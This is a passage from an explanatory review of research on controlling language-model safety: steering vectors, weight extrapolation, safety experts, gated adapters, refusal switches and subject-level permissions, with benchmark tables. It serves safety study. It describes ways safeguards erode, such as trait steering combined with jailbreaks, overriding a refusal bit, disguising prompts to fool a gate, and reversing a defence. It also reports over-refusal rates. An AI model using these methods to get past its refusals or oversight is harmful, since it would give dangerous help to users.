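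Extrapolation also made answers worse. Perin and colleagues rated the main model's answers from 1 to 5 before any further fine-tuning. Helpfulness was 2.08 for the aligned model, and at α = 1.25 it was 1.79 for LoX and 1.53 for ExPO. Factual accuracy fell from 2.50 to 2.33 with LoX and 1.93 with ExPO. They left ExPO at 1.25 out of the table's experiment because its output had broken down. When asked how to steal personal information, the ExPO model answered "No" at α = 1, but at 1.25 it replied, "This is very unforgiving of your mistakes". LoX's output broke down in a similar way at 1.5.

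The limit again depended on the model. A Mistral-7B aligned on 65,600 examples produced nonsense at settings that Llama-2 tolerated, so Perin and colleagues used α = 0.5 for it. High settings therefore also have a threshold, at which the text stops making sense. Extrapolation looks more useful to a developer hardening a model before releasing its weights than to a user looking for safer answers.

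### Where a threshold appears

| Change to the weights | Models | What happens to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Four chat models, 7 to 8 billion parameters (Peng and colleagues) | Level, then a sudden loss |
| Harmful fine-tuning direction | Llama-2-7B (Yang and colleagues) | Sharp loss after a small change |
| From base to chat model | Llama-2-7B (Peng and colleagues) | Level near the chat model, unclear further away |
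| From instruction-tuned to safety-trained model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (Shahriar and colleagues) | Preference for safe replies changes gradually; refusals not measured |
| Past the aligned model | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B (Perin and colleagues) | Llama-2 stays safe until the text breaks down; Mistral's text breaks down sooner |

The clear thresholds all lie off the line that λ follows. The safety basin therefore does not prove that safety drops suddenly as λ changes, and its width should not be treated as a safety margin for λ. A threshold between 0 and 1 is still quite possible, because the two tests along that line would have missed it or put it in the wrong place. Both tests used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, so a developer with a newer pair of models would have to measure the curve for that pair.

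## Can an adjustment made for another purpose weaken safety?

Developers can change a model's tone, personality or output format by steering its internal activations. Audits from 2026 found that this can also change how often the model answers harmful requests, even when the steering has no obvious connection to safety. For most traits, the effect is modest when people make these requests directly, but it can be very large when they use a jailbreak.

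### How a steering vector reaches refusals

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token by a long list of numbers, the activation. Steering adds a vector v of the same length at a chosen layer:

new activation = activation + m·v

The multiplier m sets the strength. At 0 the model runs normally, and a negative value pushes the activations the opposite way.

A common way to find v is to contrast examples. To make a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, developers take multiple-choice questions that each have one sycophantic answer and one non-sycophantic answer. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter attached, and record the activation at that letter. The difference between the two activations, averaged over all the questions, is v. Because the two prompts differ only in the letter, most of what is unrelated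 to sycophancy cancels out.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used an earlier method to find a vector for refusal. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones, which gave one candidate vector per layer. They then kept the candidate whose removal made the model refuse harmful requests least often, provided that adding it caused refusals of harmless requests and removing it left other output nearly unchanged. Researchers call this vector the refusal direction, and some use it to relax refusals in a single subject area.

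A steering vector made for another trait can also make refusal more or less likely. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as refusing when a score w·h passes a threshold, where h is the activation and w is a direction that picks out signs of harm. Adding a vector v with strength m changes the score by m·(w·v), whatever v was meant to do. The score rises if v points partly along w and falls if v points partly against it.

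In a made-up example, the model refuses when the score is above 0, and a tone vector at strength 1 lowers the score by 0.8. A plain harmful request scores 2.0 without the vector and 1.2 with it, so the model refuses either way. A jailbreak alone lowers the request's score from 2.0 to 0.5, and the model still refuses. With both the jailbreak and the tone vector, the score is −0.3 and the model answers.

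Li and colleagues give an example of this pattern. They asked Qwen2.5-14B for instructions on making counterfeit money, and it refused both with and without sycophancy steering. When they added a simple jailbreak, the unsteered model still refused, but the steered one gave step-by-step instructions.

### Traits unrelated to refusal

Li and colleagues tested six models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Gemma-7B-it and four Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They steered each towards or away from nine traits, including openness, sycophancy and a survival instinct, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They then gave the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both as written and with each of two simple jailbreaks. A judge model classified each reply as harmful or not.

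Steering raised harmful compliance by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was typically under 15 points. Exceptions included Qwen2.5-14B, whose compliance rose from 4% to 42% when steered towards self-awareness alone.

A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them safer. Reversing the sign of the multiplier roughly reversed the effect, so a slider that is safe in one direction may well be unsafe in the other.

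Steering also changed over-refusal rates. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced refusals of harmless requests, while the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. Changing alignment strength would produce the same trade-off, but here it comes from controls labeled for other purposes.

Scores on ordinary ability tests usually changed too little to signal that safety had weakened. At the strongest settings for three traits, Qwen2.5-14B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by at most 3.2 points, and its score on a trivia test did not change. Li and colleagues say changes were typically below 5 points across the models, although Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score changed by up to 12.

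### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain it?

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues measured the cosine between each trait vector and the refusal direction. A negative cosine means the vector pushes against refusal. For each model, they then fitted a straight line that uses the cosine to predict how fast compliance changes with the multiplier. R² is the share of the variation in this rate that the line explains.

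| Model | Drop in compliance per 0.1 of cosine, no jailbreak | R² | Drop per 0.1 of cosine, one jailbreak | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2 points | 0.66 | about 0 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 0.90 | 3.7 points | 0.87 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.2 | 0.85 | 8.2 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7 | 0.92 | 12.5 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 0.61 | 18.1 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.9 | 0.84 | 19.3 | 0.88 |

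With this jailbreak, R² is at least 0.85 for every model above 3 billion parameters. That is a close fit, though each line is fitted to only nine traits.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. The Qwen figures rise with model size under both jailbreaks, but not without one. Plain requests may be too far from the threshold for steering to push many of them over it. The same multiplier may also not steer every model equally strongly. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a follow-up by Li and Kasneci (2026), halved the multiplier for Qwen2.5-14B because that model's activations are larger at the steered layer. Part of the trend could therefore come from stronger steering rather than greater sensitivity.

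A correlation does not prove that the overlap causes the harm, so Li and colleagues removed it. They subtracted from each vector the part that lies along the refusal direction r, where r has length 1:

cleaned v = v − (v·r)·r

Removing the overlap from the vectors reduced the average shift in compliance by only about 15–25% in the models above 3 billion parameters, and by 11% in the smallest. The overlap therefore predicts the shift well but is only a small part of its cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, including r, and that later layers may rebuild the part they removed.

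Li and Kasneci looked for a better direction to remove by searching for one that met three conditions once it was gone from the steering vector:

- On harmful prompts, words that typically begin a refusal should be at least as likely as in the unsteered model.
- On prompts about the trait, the output should stay close to that of the original steering.
- On harmless prompts, refusal words should not become more likely.

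They tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) under seven attack conditions, including some they had kept out of the search. The table gives average harmful compliance, with the worst case in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original steering | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
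| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction brought compliance back to about its unsteered level or below, while the steering kept most of its intended effect. This is good evidence that the unsafe part of a trait vector can be separated from the useful part. It also means a developer can't rely on the standard refusal direction to find the unsafe part. Worst cases matter as well, since steered Llama-3.1-8B complied with 12.5% of requests on average but about half in its worst condition.

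### Harmless aims and the first few tokens

Some of the traits above, such as power-seeking, sound worrying in themselves, but Xiong and colleagues chose aims that a business might have. One steering vector made a model less likely to refuse harmless requests, and another made it answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. They built both from harmless examples and applied them to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. The developer fixed the steering in advance, and the simulated attacker could only send prompts.

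Both vectors had their intended effect. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 points across the three models. But on the 400 direct requests in HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, the vector against needless refusals raised Llama-3's harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5%. It reduced Llama-3's refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%.

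That vector concerns refusals, so a side effect on harmful requests is not very surprising. The JSON vector is a better test of whether an unrelated adjustment can weaken safety. It raised Llama-2's compliance with direct harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated jailbreak that rewrites the request until the model complies, Llama-2 complied 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the refusal-related vector.

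Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the start of the reply, where, for example, opening with a curly bracket skips the usual "I'm sorry". For both Llama-3 and Gemma, they compared next-token probabilities with and without steering at each position in 125 harmful answers written by another model. The difference was largest over the first few tokens, then quickly levelled off. This fits Chawla and colleagues' finding that mixing in a safe model for only the first few tokens restores most refusals.

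They also mapped the activations in two dimensions. With either vector, about 60% of steered harmful prompts landed on the harmless side of a dividing line. This is weaker evidence because such maps distort distances between points.

### How the effect grows with strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the response to strength for a simplified model. In it, each token has a score M, which is high if the token is much likelier in text that shows the target trait than in text that does not. Steering at strength α then gives

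steered probability ∝ original probability · exp(α·M)

This has the same form as the formula for preference training, with M in place of the reward. As α increases, a token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M of the tokens the model would currently choose. That average also rises, so it eventually exceeds the M of most tokens, and their probability starts to fall.

For example, three tokens with M values of 2, 1 and 0 might have original probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. These become 26%, 32% and 43% at α = 2, and 84%, 14% and 3% at α = 4. The middle token's probability rises and then falls, while the first token's keeps rising toward 100%.

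The total probability of all the tokens that express a trait follows an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss of quality by how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and showed that near zero it grows with the square of α, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the loss. At very high strengths, the added vector is so much larger than the rest of the activation that the output stops depending on the prompt. They found broadly the same curves in eleven real language models and twelve traits, with some exceptions where the output was dominated by punctuation.

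These formulas suggest why quality tests can miss a safety problem. As with blended logits, the log-odds of refusing change in proportion to the setting, while quality at first declines only with the square of the setting. A weak setting can therefore reduce the margin that protects refusals while the text still reads as well as before.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to manipulation, at strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. As strength increased, the target trait became more visible, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The theory predicts an S-curve rather than this inverted U, but the two are compatible because the S-curve describes the probability of words that suit the trait, and a judge can't recognise a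 trait in a reply that makes no sense.

The best strength also varied by type of behaviour. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (r = −0.05), so developers can't use it to predict success. They have to find a workable strength by trying several.

Refusals follow a similar curve when someone steers directly against them. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) did this in *Genesis Steering* with Tülu-3-8B, an open model, on 100 HarmBench requests. The table shows results for one of their vectors. A degenerate reply is one whose text has broken down.

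| Strength | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 3% | 10% | 38% | 79% | 91% | 62% | 26% |
| Degenerate replies | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 27% | 78% | 100% |

Compliance rises over several settings, most steeply between 4 and 6, so the loss of refusals looks more gradual here than at the edge of the safety basin. The drop in compliance at the highest strengths doesn't show that safety has recovered, because by then the model can hardly write. At the lower strength of 6, the model answered 79% of the requests and none of its replies were degenerate.

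A vector's direction matters more than its strength. A random vector left compliance at 4–5% at every strength in the table, even at 12, where it made a third of the replies degenerate. But Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened the safety of other models, so this result may not hold for every model.

### Steering that leaves harmless prompts alone

All of these methods add the same vector to every prompt. That also limits steering as a defence, since a push towards refusal affects harmless requests too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the push depend on the prompt:

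new activation = activation + strength·(Δ · activation)

Here Δ is a matrix. To calculate it, they first collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. They restrict Δ to respond only to those directions, so the added vector is close to zero on harmless prompts. They then fit Δ so that it turns the activations of malicious prompts into the refusal vector. Raising the strength pushes malicious prompts towards refusal and barely affects harmless ones.

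They tested three models against seven kinds of jailbreak. Each cell below gives the results for the original model, the model with an ordinary refusal vector, and the model with AlphaSteer, in that order.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless but risky-looking requests answered | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% / 100% / 92% | 92% / 4% / 91% | 81% / 65% / 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% / 100% / 97% | 97% / 72% / 96% | 96% / 1% / 95% |
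| Gemma-2-9B | 25% / 99% / 98% | 82% / 6% / 79% | 79% / 0% / 79% |

The ordinary refusal vector stopped nearly every jailbreak but made the models almost useless. AlphaSteer stopped slightly fewer and preserved nearly all of the models' ability. With a simpler alternative, which adds the refusal vector only when a prompt resembles known attacks, all three models scored zero on mathematics, apparently because the method misclassified the problems as attacks.

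Even with AlphaSteer, one kind of jailbreak succeeded against Llama 37% of the time. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or larger ones. AlphaSteer's protection of harmless prompts also depends on how well the sample used to build Δ covers what people ask.

The results show that steering does not inherently involve a trade-off between safety and usefulness. But a tone control needs the opposite guarantee, that its vector has little effect on harmful prompts. AlphaSteer does not provide this guarantee, though Li and Kasneci's learned direction comes closer to doing so. Sheng and colleagues also warn that someone could fit the same kind of matrix to the reversed refusal vector to help jailbreaks succeed.

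### Testing a control for tone or persona

A developer should assume that any steering control may affect safety until tests show otherwise, even one labeled "warmth", "persona" or "JSON". Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The jailbreak results above are a reason to include attacks even if the model still refuses every plain harmful request.

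Testing on one safety benchmark isn't enough. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied a related technique. Developers add a trait vector while fine-tuning a model, to stop it from learning the trait from its training data, and leave the vector out when the model runs. They tested strengths from 0 to 3 on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and the text stayed coherent.

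Safety changed much more, and the direction depended on the benchmark. With a sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B's harmful compliance was 48% at both ends of the range on HarmBench, but it fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT and rose from 42% to 59% on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that the vector had no effect on safety, improved it or weakened it, depending on which one they chose.

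With a hallucination vector, the same model's compliance on HarmBench fell from 91% to 6%. Much of that improvement probably came from reversing the effects of fine-tuning on hallucination data, which had weakened the model's refusals. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Refusal rates don't capture every side effect either. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors taken from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base can cause misaligned behaviour across unrelated kinds of task, which a test limited to the subject of the fine-tuning would miss.

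## Can safety be adjusted separately from the rest of a model's behaviour?

Several research groups have built controls that change how often a model refuses harmful requests while leaving its scores on knowledge tests almost unchanged. They have had less success keeping the controls from affecting its responses to harmless requests, and allowing a model to discuss one dangerous subject can also lead it to discuss a related one.

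The strength setting λ scales everything that alignment training changed, including style, ability and refusals. Adjusting safety separately requires a component trained only for safety, so that scaling it changes little else.

### Safety experts and a safety temperature

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, add such a component to a released, aligned model and leave its original weights as they were. They build it in four steps:

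1. At each layer, they train a simple classifier to tell 1,000 harmful prompts from 915 harmless ones using the model's activations. They pick the three layers where it does best, which are layers 13, 17 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. In each of these layers, they make three copies of the feed-forward block, the part that processes each token on its own. The copies become "safety experts", and the original block stays as the general expert.
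3. They train the safety experts on the harmful prompts and safe replies to them, with the original block switched off.
4. They freeze all the experts and train only a router, which scores the four experts for each token. It learns to favour the safety experts on harmful prompts and the original block on harmless ones. The two experts with the highest scores run, and the layer blends their outputs.

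The safety temperature, τ, runs from 0 to 1. It adds (0.5 − τ)·C to the router's score for the general expert and (τ − 0.5)·C/3 to its score for each safety expert, where C is a constant. At τ = 0.5 both terms are zero, so routing depends only on the router's own scores. The software also divides all the scores by a number that is about 0.5 in the middle of the range and nearly zero at both ends, which makes routing almost all-or-nothing at the extremes.

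As a hypothetical example, suppose the router scores the general expert 0.2 above three equally rated safety experts, and C is 3. The general expert supplies 83% of the layer's blended output at τ = 0.4 and 60% at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.6 it supplies nothing, because only two experts can run and two safety experts now outscore it. Routing for a single token can therefore change abruptly, but average behaviour can still change smoothly if different tokens switch experts at different values of τ.

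At τ = 0, the original block produces almost all of the output. Sun and colleagues call this setting the "vanilla" model, meaning the aligned model as released. This is the most important difference from λ, whose lowest ordinary setting gives the reference model, which may never have learned to refuse. But at low τ, the model is only as safe as the original. At τ = 0.1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B described an attack on a utility company in reply to a role-play prompt that it refused at τ = 1.

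The extra experts increase the size of Llama-3.1-8B by 19.8%, from 8.03 to 9.62 billion parameters. Because only two experts run at a time, computation rises by 7.3%, whereas mixing two models' outputs doubles it.

### What the safety temperature changes

Sun and colleagues varied τ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them reasoning models. Measurements this closely spaced are missing for mixed outputs. As τ rose, average safety on four sets of harmful prompts improved steadily, while average scores for knowledge, coding and mathematics stayed largely flat. The models also became more cautious about the harmless prompts in XSTest.

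They plot the full sweep as curves, but they give figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at two settings:

| Test | Original model | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 42.8% | 70.4% | 86.4% |
| Safe replies to toxic requests from real conversations (WildChat) | 61.1% | 75.7% | 82.7% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 92.8% | 82.8% | 79.2% |
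| Knowledge (MMLU) | 68.4% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Mathematics (Math-500) | 71.0% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

If the original model counts as τ = 0, resistance to jailbreaks grew by between 5 and 6 percentage points for each 0.1 of τ in both intervals. There is no sign of a threshold, although one could easily go undetected with only three data points. Performance in mathematics improved, perhaps because the safety examples for this model included written reasoning.

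At τ = 0.5, five of the six models refused more harmless prompts than before. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose average safety rose from 80.8% to 92.6% while the share of harmless prompts it answered stayed about the same (93.6% before and 94.0% after). Qwen2.5-7B's average safety rose from 78.6% to 91.6%, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 96.4% to 82.0%. For the other four models, that share fell by 6 to 12 percentage points.

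GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and Sun and colleagues counted every reply rated below 5 as safe, so the safety percentages can include harmful replies. The increases are still large, but more than 7.4% of the replies may have contained something harmful where the reported figure is 92.6%.

Scores for general ability may also miss small losses. Llama-3.1-8B's average barely changed, but its accuracy on GSM8K, which the average doesn't include, fell from 73.1% to 70.1%.

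An external filter separates safety from other behaviour more completely, since any prompt that gets past it reaches an unaltered model. Sun and colleagues compared UpSafe°C, which does alter the model, with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 65.2% of prompts alone, 79.6% with Llama Guard 3 as a filter and 90.8% with UpSafe°C's safety experts.

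A separate component can also protect safety during further training. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of 90% school mathematics and 10% harmful examples, while keeping the safety experts and routers frozen. Its safety score on WildJailbreak fell from 90.8% to 76.8%, compared with a fall from 77.6% to 33.6% for a version that had received ordinary safety training. This protection works only if the experts stay frozen, which a provider can ensure on its own servers but not after releasing the weights.

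### A strength computed from the prompt

*CLEAR* (2026) has no setting for anyone to turn. A small network, the gate, reads the model's activations for the prompt and computes a strength g between 0 and 1. The model then applies

weights = original weights + g·(safety adapter)

An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers can train without changing the model's existing weights. The formula resembles weight interpolation, but here the added difference comes only from training on harmful prompts with safe replies, and its strength varies with the prompt. The gate sets g before the reply begins, and g stays fixed until the reply ends.

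Comparing the gated adapter with one that is always fully on shows what conditional strength adds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored as follows:

| Test | Original model | Adapter always on | Adapter with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (HarmBench) | 32.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 2.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.1% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 63.6% |

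The gate preserved most of the mathematics performance that the constant adapter lost, but none of the lost knowledge performance. With Gemma-2-2B, the gate doubled the over-refusal rate from 4.8% to 9.6%, while with the constant adapter it was 4.4%.

It is also unclear how much of the separation comes from the gate. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the adapter's average strength was only 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, yet harmful compliance fell from 22.5% to 0.25% and mathematics performance did not drop. If the adapter is applied almost as strongly to harmless prompts as to harmful ones, it must have learned to have little effect on the harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was larger, at 0.24, and the gate distinguished the two kinds of prompt much more reliably.

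When a harmful prompt gets a low g, the only protection is the original model's refusals. *CLEAR* acknowledges this weakness. An attacker can therefore target the gate instead of the model, by disguising a harmful request so that the gate scores it as harmless.

### A switch for refusals

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) reduce the control to a single bit. They insert a module halfway through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that classifies the prompt and sets the bit to 1 for "help" or 0 for "refuse". The later layers use the bit as they generate the reply.

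To make the bit control refusals and nothing else, Feng and colleagues took 9,000 ordinary prompts and paired each with two replies. They trained the model to give the helpful reply when the bit was 1 and a stock refusal when it was 0. Since the prompt was the same both times, only the bit could tell the model which reply to produce. A person can also set the bit by hand, which makes it possible to test the switch and the classifier separately on XSTest:

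| Bit | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no bit | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Set by hand to "refuse" | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Set by hand to "help" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Set by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The switch works almost perfectly, but the classifier makes mistakes. It separated harmful from harmless prompts in its own held-out data, but it caused the model to refuse "How can I kill a Python process?", an ordinary programming question. Its harmless training examples came from a collection of general instructions and its harmful ones from a safety collection, so it could have learned to rely on alarming words. Adding the module also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 36.1% to 24.0% with the bit set to "help".

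Overriding the bit removes the added protection in one step and leaves only the model's original refusals. These were weak in this model, so the refusal rate for harmful requests drops from 99.5% to 39%. Feng and colleagues point out that an override, unlike a jailbreak, requires access to the model's internals, and that a deployed system would need access controls on the bit. A provider can at least read the bit and record when someone changes it, but has no such record when refusal is spread over billions of weights.

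### Policies in words

A single number or bit can't distinguish one forbidden subject from another. Controllable Safety Alignment instead puts a written policy in the model's system prompt. To train models to follow such policies, Zhang and colleagues sorted prompts into eight categories of risk, generated policies that allow different combinations of them, and scored possible replies. A reply got a small penalty for each allowed risk it contained, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a large one for each forbidden risk. They then trained the model to prefer replies with low penalties, so it learned to answer requests the policy allowed without including forbidden content.

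Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested on 3,200 prompts under eight policies, three of which involved kinds of risk left out of training. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was helpful and obeyed the policy.

| | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar policies, before training | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Familiar policies, after training | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Unfamiliar policies, before training | 14.7% | 2.9% |
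| Unfamiliar policies, after training | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training made the model far more useful under a permissive policy but more than doubled the rate of forbidden answers. General ability fell by less than one point on average, and performance on four ordinary safety tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the increase in forbidden answers. On a separate set of prompts written by specialists, the model most often broke its policy when a request was partly allowed and partly forbidden. GPT-4o received only the first stage of the training, on example replies, and its rate of forbidden answers under familiar policies rose from 0.8% to 13.3%.

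Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, add a fixed minimum to this idea. They trained Qwen3-8B to check every request against a global policy on the gravest risks, such as child safety and violent extremism. The model applies the deployer's policy only if the request passes that check. With the global policy alone, 95.9% of replies to public safety tests were safe, compared with 70.8% for the original model. They contrast this with TinyR1-Safety-8B, in which a change of mode affects every subject at once. Switching it to a more permissive mode lowered its safety from 96.7% to 62.4%.

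Si and colleagues call the global policy "non-overridable" and trained the model to reject attempts to change it. But the model enforces the policy only through behaviour learned in training, so a sufficiently good jailbreak could still defeat it, as jailbreaks defeat other trained refusals.

Switching off a safety policy doesn't always have the intended effect. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trains a network that produces a new adapter for any chosen set of written policies. With every policy on, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave safe replies 97.6% of the time, up from 80.0%. Turning off a policy reduced safety in some categories but had little effect in others, such as violence, because the original model already refused those requests.

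The influence of a single written instruction is adjustable too. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a one-sentence safety instruction for Gemma 3 1B raised harmful compliance from 13.8% to 26.5% and cut over-refusal from 19.6% to 11.6%. They then optimised the instruction to change the model's activations strongly on harmful requests and hardly at all on harmless ones. Varying the weight between these aims traded one error rate against the other, and at some weights both were lower than with the original instruction. The developer has to choose the weight while optimising the instruction and cannot change it during generation.

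### Permission for one subject

Safety experts, gated adapters and the safety bit all add protection to a released model, so their lowest setting leaves that model unchanged. A vaccine researcher may need a model less restrictive than the released one, but only in biology. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this purpose. The provider trains one small adapter for each sensitive subject, which relaxes refusals on that subject and is meant to preserve the model's behaviour everywhere else. The provider keeps all the adapters on its servers and loads those that match a customer's verified permissions. The customer receives only the model's replies.

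The provider can combine adapters for a customer with several permissions, without training a new one for each combination. It can also withdraw an adapter without altering the model. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has already verified the customer, which is itself difficult.

The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused from two sets: expert questions in three hazardous fields, and general harmful requests covering violence, hate, disinformation, sexual content and illegal acts.

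| Subject allowed | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Chemistry | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Allowing chemistry questions did not affect cybersecurity, but it weakened refusals in biology. A customer cleared only for chemistry would get a reply to a quarter of the biology questions, compared with 7% before. Some effect on biology is unsurprising because the two fields overlap. Overlap is a weaker explanation for the drop in general refusals from 0.99 to 0.85 after cybersecurity was allowed, and a provider that tested only neighbouring fields would have missed that drop.

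A reply can be wrong, so accuracy has to be measured separately. Across the three adapters, the model answered 54% of questions correctly in the permitted field and 7% in the other two fields. For an older method, which steers activations only on certain prompts, the corresponding figures were 45% and 41%, so the adapters are much more selective. The questions have short, fixed answers, so the results do not show how much practical help someone could get in a longer conversation.

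Precision also depends on which other subjects the provider chooses to protect. The adapters' training includes examples from subjects that the model should keep refusing. When Tan and colleagues left an unrelated subject out of these examples, the model usually still refused requests about it. But refusals of disinformation weakened when they allowed hateful content, a closely related subject, and left disinformation out of the examples. A provider therefore has to anticipate which subjects are closely related to the one it is allowing.

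The same method can make a model stricter. With a policy for a publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions, Llama-2-7B-chat correctly declined 86% of requests about forbidden subjects such as alcohol, up from 35%. It still handled all permitted requests correctly.

### How complete is the separation?

Three of the projects used both XSTest and MMLU, so we can roughly compare their side effects. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points.

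| Method and model | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety experts at τ = 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B (Sun and colleagues) | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Safety experts at τ = 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B (Sun and colleagues) | −14.4 | +0.1 |
| Gated adapter, Llama-3-8B (*CLEAR*) | −2.0 | −3.1 |
| Gated adapter, Qwen2.5-7B (*CLEAR*) | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Safety bit set by the classifier, Llama-3.2-1B (Feng and colleagues) | −62.0 | −4.5 |

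Knowledge is easier to preserve than willingness to answer harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmless prompts rose far more with safety experts than with a gated adapter, so a large increase in over-refusal does not seem unavoidable for this model. However, the two projects used different training data, and neither tested the other's version of the model on its own harmful prompts.

The best evidence that safety can be adjusted separately comes from open Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues extend this evidence to a 14-billion-parameter model, while the safety bit exists only in a 1-billion-parameter model. Hardly any of these experiments examined tone or style, which a global setting also changes. Zhang and colleagues came closest by using MT-Bench, where their trained Llama model lost 1.7 points out of 100.

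Evidence also suggests that ordinary alignment training does not store safety in a separate place. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for directions in weights and activations that affect safety alone. The directions that strongly affected behaviour amplified both usefulness and harmfulness, and harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions.

This is consistent with the success of the classifiers in UpSafe°C and CLEAR, because a classifier can learn to tell two kinds of prompt apart even if the model processes both with much the same mechanisms. But the overlap suggests that a developer with only a reference model and an aligned model will struggle to extract a safety-only setting from the difference between them. The more promising controls add a component and train it specifically to control safety.

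## How does risk change when a user can choose the least safe setting?

Even if the average rate at which a model complies with harmful requests changes smoothly with the setting, a user who wants one particular harmful answer can look for a setting that produces it and ask again after each refusal. The risk from such a user depends on the worst permitted setting and the number of tries.

### The arithmetic of trying every setting

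Suppose a provider permits ten settings, and at each one the model answers 2% of harmful requests. If failures are independent across settings and every harmful request is equally likely to be answered, the chance that the model refuses at all ten settings is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A user who tries all ten therefore gets a harmful answer about 18% of the time.

Failures are often correlated, though, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. In each of these four invented cases the average is 2% at every setting:

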